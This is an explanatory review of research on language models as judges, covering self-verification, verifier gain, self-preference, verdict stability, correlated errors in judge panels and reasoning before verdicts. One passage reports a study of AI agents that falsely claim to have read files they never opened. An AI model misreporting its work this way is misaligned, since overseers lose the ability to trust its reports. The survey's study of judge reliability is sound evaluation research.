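GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions from each test, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. Rewording the review prompt reduced some losses but produced no gain. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

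Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But the test has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options whenever it was told it was wrong would fix half of its errors in two tries and score about 88%.

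With nine responses per problem, a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote scored 88.2%.

Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several correction methods on newer models, using about 100 questions per dataset. On MATH, one method that relies only on the model's own feedback raised average accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8%, and another lowered it to 65.0%. The first method's largest gain was on GPQA, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the low starting score may partly reflect a problem with the original prompt or answer format.

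### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues measured how much a solver benefits from resampling until a judge accepts a solution. They call this quantity verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of accepted solutions − solver's accuracy

If the solver's accuracy is p, the judge accepts a share t of the correct solutions, and its false acceptance rate is f, then:

verifier gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

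Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 57 of the 60 correct ones. If it also accepts half of the 40 wrong ones, 57 of the 77 accepted solutions are correct, or 74%, which is 14 points above the solver's 60%. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, 57 of 89 are correct, or 64%, a gain of 4 points.

The gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the first judge's gain falls from 14 points to 4.5, because there are fewer errors to remove.

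To test the metric, Lu and colleagues ran the resampling procedure on 144 pairs of solvers and judges, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted which pairs improved most, and was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. It is less reliable for estimating how much a pair will improve. The 14 points in the example assume that the solver has a 60% chance on every problem. If it instead always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, resampling won't help, because the judge will eventually accept a wrong answer to each problem the solver can't solve.

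### Judging oneself, one's family and others

The 37 models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. The main comparisons used the other 21, which came from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, and a DeepSeek family of Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME, GPQA, CommonSenseQA, two sections of the knowledge test MMLU, and three sets of generated puzzles (3-SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication). The judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The prompt presented every solution as a student's answer, so models were not told when they were judging their own work.

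Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger when they judged solutions from their own family, and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. But the better a model was at solving, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself and its family, while its false acceptance rate for other families fell slightly. Overall accuracy can hide this when most solutions are correct.

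Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after the post-training that teaches them to reason. Post-training made them better solvers, reduced the gain from judging their own solutions, and increased the gain from judging other model families' solutions.

The researchers measured how similar two models were by numerically comparing the meaning of their solutions, much as ConsistRM does with critiques. The more similar the solver and judge were, the more often the judge accepted wrong solutions. Across families, the gain also shrank as similarity increased, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

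Lu and colleagues divide the 21 models into four families, but three of these families, containing 17 of the models, are versions of Qwen. A judge unrelated to the model it checks might therefore help more than the cross-family averages indicate.

### Harder errors or shared blind spots?

These results don't prove that models favour their own mistakes. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is also strong, but the cross-family averages include much weaker solvers, which make more errors and may make more obvious ones.

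Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that weaker solvers' errors are easier to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. This effect of solver strength could explain part of the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification.

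A fairer test gives every judge the same set of wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this for questions about medical images. Six open models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that would otherwise accept 60% of a set of wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% if the answers were its own.

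A likely reason is that judges often check a solution by solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues saw judges write their own solutions and compare the results. In Jin and colleagues' study, models that answered a question again without seeing their first wrong answer gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. A second attempt that repeats the error will seem to confirm it, much as correlated errors can make a panel of judges agree on a wrong verdict.

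Models that judge audio reasoning show a similar pattern. In *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models marked each step of 3,872 written solutions to questions about speech, music and other sounds. Six of these critics had also written the solutions, and four of the six judged their own solutions less accurately than the others'. The four included the three best critics of the six, and the best two, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, had the largest gaps. The other two models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, judged their own solutions more accurately.

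This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that strong models have the most trouble judging themselves, and extends it from whole solutions to individual steps. But Zhao and colleagues did not adjust for the difficulty of each model's errors, so their result is weaker evidence of a blind spot than Jin and colleagues' result.

### Getting a fresh look from the same model

A developer with only one model could try to make it treat its answer as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in a model's own response or in the user's message. Across 14 models not trained for long reasoning, models reached the correct answer on average 64.5% less often when the error was in their own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%.

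However, some of the planted errors were trivial for the models to correct, such as an answer that is off by one. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Lu and colleagues' prompt presented solutions as a student's, so the small gains from self-verification can't be due simply to models knowing the work was theirs.

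Jin and colleagues had more success by narrowing the question. The model first answers again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers differ, the system identifies the smallest visible detail that would decide between them. A fresh copy of the model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the system withdraws its approval if the observation doesn't support the original answer.

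In a first test, this check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones. Based on the underlying counts, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from about 43% to 46%. The check cannot catch an error that the second attempt repeats.

### Do reasoning models already check their work?

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from judging their own solutions because they already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The idea would also explain why *Mind the Gap* (2024) found modest gains from self-verification in older models. On GSM8K, for example, step-by-step verdicts improved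 six of the seven Qwen-1.5 models by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

Counting phrases shows that a model writes as if it were checking, but not that the checks work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer. The eight included Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model that Lu and colleagues also tested. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning used 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

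These checks correct so few errors that they can hardly have removed most of the benefit of adding a separate judge. But Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the first complete answer, and a model may catch more of its errors before then.

Three experiments would test the explanation more directly:

- Turn off Qwen3's reasoning mode when it solves the problems, but keep the same judge. If built-in checking is what reduces the gain, the judge should catch a larger share of the errors in these solutions.
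- Cut each solution off at its first answer, before the later checks, and ask the model to judge it. This would show whether a separate verdict catches the same errors as the built-in checks.
- Have the solver and an equally capable model from another family judge the same solutions. If built-in checking has already removed the detectable errors, neither should help much. If only the outside judge helps, the solver has blind spots that the other model doesn't share.

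Lu and colleagues already have verdicts for many such pairs, but their published averages combine different solvers. They also cut outputs off at 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a final answer. If this removed mostly hard problems from the results of models that reason at length, those models would look more accurate, and a judge would have less room to improve their results.

### Why mathematics gains more than factual recall

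The largest gains came on AIME, GSM8K, 3-SAT and Sudoku. Checking a Sudoku solution only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box, which is easier than finding the missing numbers. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, where checking offers no comparable shortcut, and on GPQA, MMLU and CommonSenseQA, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

Recognising a fact can still be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a correct fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original ones declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

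Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the facts with the least written coverage, could recognise but not state those with more coverage, and could do both for those with the most.

Lu and colleagues may have missed this advantage because their knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so the solver only had to recognise the right answer. But the wrong answers in Davidson and colleagues' tests were not the models' own mistakes, which are probably harder to reject. When the open models were trained to update a fact, they gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct.

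### Which models the evidence covers

All of Lu and colleagues' models have downloadable weights and came out between mid-2024 and spring 2025. Zhou and colleagues' models are from roughly the same period and include GPT-4o, while Huang and colleagues' date from 2023. The medical and audio studies include newer models, such as Gemma 4, but the models that judged their own work were fairly small. Davidson and colleagues tested more recent frontier models, but not on the models' own errors.

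None of these studies had two frontier models from 2026 judge the same set of errors, including both their own and each other's. A developer with labelled problems can compare judges for a particular solver by calculating each judge's verifier gain, which takes only one round of verdicts and no resampling.

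## Repeated verdicts and panels of judges: stable results that can be wrong

A judge that chooses its words partly at random can give different verdicts on the same answer. Developers deal with this by asking it several times and taking the majority verdict, or by asking several judges. Both methods reduce the effect of chance, but repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and a panel can't correct one that most of its judges share.

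### How often a judge repeats itself

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On each trial the judge picked the better response or declared a tie. Yagubyan took each judge's majority verdict over the 50 trials as the reference, and a single trial matched it 86.6% of the time. To find out how many trials a developer would need, Yagubyan drew smaller sets at random and compared their majorities with the reference. The results depended heavily on the question:

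| Questions | Single trials that differed from the majority | Trials needed to match it 90% of the time | Trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 most stable | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 least stable | 23.6% | 15 | more than 50 |

The stable questions were mostly about factual knowledge, role-play and extracting information, and the unstable ones about coding, writing and reasoning. On the unstable questions, even 50 redrawn trials fell short of 95% because some reference majorities were very narrow. If a judge prefers one response 52% of the time, two separate sets of 50 trials will often pick different winners.

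These percentages measure how often the judge agrees with its own majority verdict. The paper calls the other verdicts "incorrect", but it had no human labels to check them against. When the majority verdict is wrong, any correct verdicts count as errors.

After 50 trials each, the two judges also reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions. At least one judge must be wrong on each of those seven, unless the question has no right answer. Rewording the instructions changed a judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

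Yagubyan deliberately made the test hard by choosing pairs of responses that were similar in quality. The order of the two responses also varied at random between trials, so some of the changes in verdict may come from a preference for one position.

### Stability at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, so a judge should give the same verdict every time, but in practice it often doesn't. In Yagubyan's test, setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of verdicts outside the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

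Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found the same problem with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge compared 50 pairs of responses to prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, ten times each at temperature zero. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten, any two runs had about a 32% chance of disagreeing. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud services process requests in batches, which can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic and so change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. The experiment did not test this explanation.

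Another judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more stable in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026). The researchers asked AI agents to review collections of files and checked whether their reports were honest about what they had read. In 774 cases, the agent had left at least one file unopened. Claude judged each of these reports eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91.1%). A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

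Opus had an easier task than Gemini. It chose among three defined categories: the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, didn't mention that it hadn't, or admitted that it hadn't. The prompt included a program's record of which files the agent had opened, so Opus mainly had to compare the agent's report with that record. In 43 of the 69 cases without a unanimous verdict, Opus's verdicts were split between a false claim and an omission. Gemini had to choose the better of two open-ended responses, with no definition to settle close cases.

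The task alone doesn't explain how often verdicts change between runs, because judges also differ on the same task. In Ayyagari's full experiment, which used all 500 Arena-Hard prompts and responses from ten models, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only 0.13% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates may be too low, since Ayyagari did nothing to stop the service from reusing stored replies. Separating the effect of the task from that of the judge would require giving the same judge both tasks.

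Unstable verdicts do less harm when a developer only needs an average over many comparisons. The changes in Gemini's verdicts largely cancelled out, and its top one, top three and top five models stayed the same in all ten runs. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, based mostly on how vendors position their models and on public leaderboards. Gemini's verdicts matched 12 of these expectations in every run, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them, a disagreement that repeating the Gemini runs would not have revealed.

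### When a vote raises accuracy

Finding out whether voting makes a judge more accurate requires comparing its verdicts with outside labels. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

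| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The vote gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off harms performance, but the losses were no larger than the usual variation between runs for two of the judges and about equal to it for the third. It is safer to conclude only that repeatability did not improve accuracy. The vote may have done better because it can draw on several lines of reasoning, as self-consistency does with sampled answers, while a fixed run follows only one.

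Qwen3 was the most accurate and the most stable of the three on this task. It was much less stable when it compared chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, where it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on narrower questions. Its benchmark has 2,458 human-labelled items, each asking whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work meets one written requirement. Six judges voted repeatedly on a fifth of the items. Accuracy rose, mostly over the first three to five votes. The gain was larger for the coding records, which average about 49,000 tokens, than for the reports, which average about 7,000. In a longer record, a judge may be more likely to miss a detail on one reading and notice it on the next.

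More votes added little because the remaining errors tended to recur. Peng and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of leading models and found two common kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, and some added conditions the requirement didn't mention. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional steps in coding tasks as compulsory.

### Stable scores that differ from human ratings

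In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that the more stable of two judges was less accurate. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the two judges, both small open models, scored each answer three times with the same instructions.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that got the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
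| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama repeated its score more often than Qwen but was about nine points further from the human ratings. Chance could explain the difference in their correlations with the human ratings, but not the difference in distance. Llama did worst on mathematics, where its scores barely correlated with the human ones (0.03, against 0.51 for Qwen).

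Averaging repeated scores would hardly improve Llama's scores, because it nearly always gives the same score each time, and that score is usually too high. A developer with some human scores could subtract the average difference from Llama's scores, but this would not change their correlation with the human scores.

The experiment covers only two weak judges and one very weak model's answers. GPT-2 probably wrote mostly poor answers, and correlations tend to be lower when quality varies little. The result still shows that a developer can't choose between judges on stability alone. Choosing the most stable judge would have worked in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, but here it would have meant choosing the worse one.

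### Nine judges and about two effective votes

A panel of different models might avoid the biases of any single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither.

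Each pair already had labels from 100 people. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct and scored each judge 1 on each pair where it disagreed with that label and 0 where it agreed. Each judge therefore had a list of 1,000 scores. Kohli calculated the correlation between the lists for each of the 36 possible pairs of judges, and the average was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this average into a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with the same variance v and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is:

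v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent judges it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges provide nine effective votes if their average correlation, r, is 0, and one if r is 1. In Kohli's panel, r is 0.391, so the nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. With the same r, five judges would provide 1.95, and a panel of any size would provide no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

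The number measures how much the panel's average error varies, so it doesn't mean the panel is as accurate as two judges. Kohli estimated the loss of accuracy separately by simulating nine independent judges with the real judges' error patterns, including higher error rates on items where people disagreed more. The table also includes a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a test of which of two explanations fits a situation better (AlphaNLI), and RewardBench's comparisons of responses.

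| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, the main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did clearly worse than its best member on three of the four tests and about as well on the other. But the nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main test, and the panel's vote beat that average by more than four points. The panel of 15 models on Colombian law showed a similar pattern.

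### Were the judges really wrong?

All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items, found by multiplying their error rates, would be 0.04. All nine agreed with the majority on 290 items, about ten times the number expected under independence.

Some of the 51 items are debatable. In 36 of them, human disagreement was in the top third of the sample, and in 22 the most common human label received fewer than half of the 100 votes. On average, 35% of people agreed with the panel's answer. A debatable item may show only that the judges resolved an ambiguous sentence differently from most people.

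But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. It had even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

The judges also shared a bias toward calling pairs contradictory. In 26 of the 51 cases, the panel called a pair contradictory when most people did not, although people had labeled only 16.5% of all the pairs that way. Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature made almost no difference to the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

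### Choosing a more varied panel

Using models from different companies helped only a little. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the remaining seven provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 from an average group of seven.

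Selecting judges by their measured correlations works better. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16, so they alone provide 1.72 effective votes. The best group of five provides 2.17, about the same as all nine. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.20 would provide about 3.5 effective votes, if a developer could find them.

Less correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes, since the judges' individual error rates matter too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If their false acceptance rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, it is:

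p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both judges accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each judge's false acceptance rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A developer who replaces an accurate judge with a less accurate one for variety may therefore get more shared errors.

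Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. Shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another measurement method they rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activity, so written verdicts might behave differently.

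Newer judges on more specific tasks may share fewer errors. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 16% for research reports and 21% for coding records. If overlap means the share of items both judges got wrong among those at least one got wrong, and each judge is wrong about 10% of the time, the correlations between their errors are roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Three such judges would provide about two effective votes, compared with 1.7 at Kohli's average correlation. Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes from single judges but not a panel of these three.

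### What a few human labels can add

Developers can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give judges pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two judges that each accept both share an error. Swapping the order of two responses exposes contradictions in a similar way. But if both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In the paper's tests of yes-or-no answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

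Human labels can reveal the rest. They also show which judge is best. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench. With 200 labelled items, a judge's measured accuracy would typically be off by about three points, so a developer could probably detect a gap like the one on SNLI but not the 0.2-point difference on MNLI. Kohli found that 200 to 300 labelled items were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes.

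Using the labels to weight the votes helped less. Giving more accurate judges more weight added only 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three tests. Weights that also accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

People can also review some of the panel's verdicts. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answers come from the same pool of human labels and the calculation assumes that people's errors on each item are independent.

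Human review should include both items on which the judges disagree and a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was right on 63.1% of the items with disagreement, compared with 90.9% of those with a unanimous verdict. Reviewing every disagreement would have covered 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but people would have had to label 681 of the 1,000 items. It would also have missed the other 29 errors, where all nine judges gave the same wrong label. A random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would have included about nine errors.

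## When reasoning before the verdict improves a judge

Critic-style judging assumes that a judge reaches better verdicts if it writes out its reasoning first, but the evidence so far is mixed. Reasoning made the feedback model in Constitutional AI more accurate, but it lowered the accuracy of Kohli's nine-judge panel. A cleaner test is to have one model judge the same answers with its reasoning mode on and off. The model may solve the problem itself instead of critiquing the answer, but the comparison still tests whether reasoning first improves verdicts.

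### Small judges with reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave three small Qwen3 models the response pairs from RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. They also tried several ways to help a judge that didn't use its reasoning mode. These are the accuracies of the largest of the three, Qwen3-4B, with the compute each method used relative to the plain judge:

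| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
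| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning before the verdict added about 19 points on both Chat Hard and the reasoning questions, 3.5 on safety and 1 on ordinary chat. Combining several verdicts used more compute than reasoning but added less than a point on average, as expected if the judge makes mostly the same mistakes each time.

The exception was safety, where the rubric helped more than reasoning did. The rubric described a proper refusal and the failures to penalise, and a judge can't work out a developer's policy by thinking harder about the responses. But the rubric helped only judges able to apply it, and it lowered the safety score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 47.8% to 44.0%. That model scored below 50%, the level of guessing, on both safety and Chat Hard, with or without reasoning.

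The compute figures understate the added cost of reasoning for many developers because they include the work of reading the prompt and both responses, which is the same with or without reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, counted tokens instead and found that reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many, depending on the dataset. For a developer who pays mainly for output, the increase in cost will be closer to these ratios.

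Reasoning also made the judge's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Jayarao and colleagues took 1,000 RewardBench items and swapped the order of the responses, added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, inserted an irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work, or made similar changes. On average, verdicts were consistent 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without it. When a model padded the worse response, consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. Reasoning slightly lowered consistency in three cases. Naming the supposed author of a response (such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert") changed a few more verdicts in RewardBench's Chat and Chat Hard categories, and mentioning the author's demographic group changed very slightly more in Chat.

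### Where reasoning helps, adds little or hurts

Zhang and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The non-reasoning judges still wrote a short explanation, so the study compares brief reasoning with much longer reasoning. The gains from longer reasoning were largest, relative to the extra computation, in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, longer reasoning helped little and sometimes made judgments worse. The researchers found three patterns when they read individual cases.

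Reasoning helps when the judge has to check steps. In the duck-egg problem, a judge that only glances at two neat solutions could choose either, while one that redoes the subtraction may notice that the muffins were left out.

Reasoning before the verdict adds little when the right choice is obvious. If one response gives the capital of Australia as Canberra and the other gives it as Sydney, a judge that knows the capital needs no analysis, and one that doesn't is unlikely to work it out by reasoning.

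Reasoning before the verdict can also hurt when the judge brings in irrelevant considerations. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, and one response gives the word while the other adds a paragraph of background. A judge that reasons at length may start comparing depth and detail, and choose the response that ignored the instruction. DeepSeek had to penalise its proof critic for a similar problem, inventing faults, but here the judge's observations may be true and still irrelevant.

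Jayarao and colleagues counted how often the two modes disagreed, which shows the harm as well as the benefit. The figures are percentages of all items in each category:

| | Only reasoning was right | Only non-reasoning was right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Chat Hard | 22.5 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| Safety | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 16.6 | 1.7 | 14.9 |

Some of these differences would have appeared anyway, because a judge doesn't always repeat its own verdict. On ordinary chat, nearly as many verdicts got worse as got better. The net gain on the reasoning questions is about four points smaller than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

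### Two measures of consistency that need no labels

These studies relied on labelled pairs to find out which verdicts were right. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE that uses no labels and checks only whether a judge's verdicts fit together. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 possible pairs of answers to a question, once in each order, and may declare a tie. Its 30 verdicts on each question produce two scores, and lower is better for both:

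- **Intra-pair instability (IPI)** is the share of the 15 pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. If it changes on three pairs, IPI is 3/15, or 0.2.
- **Weak total order violation (TOV)** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

TOV can detect contradictions that IPI misses. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in both presentation orders, its IPI for these three pairs is zero, but no ranking fits the verdicts. The smallest fix is to reverse the verdict on A and C in both orders, so TOV is 2.

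TOV usually adds little to IPI. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times IPI, and it is usually only slightly higher. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers of clearly different quality, 15 times its IPI was 1.08 and its TOV was 1.09. So most of the inconsistency SAGE measures comes from verdicts that change with the order of the answers.

The easy version of SAGE uses answers from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. This is more like the task of a judge that supplies training rewards, which also has to compare several outputs from one model. Feng and colleagues ran 13 judges with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict, and again with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. These are the IPI scores for seven of them:

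| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
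| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |

On the easy version, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard version, seven became less consistent and six more consistent, although some of these changes were tiny. Feng and colleagues describe a divide between weaker judges, which need the explanation, and stronger ones, which can do without it, but some results don't fit it. GPT-4o-mini improved without an explanation on both versions, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse. The prompt removed only the written explanation. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still reason internally before they answer, so their small changes don't show that they can judge without reasoning.

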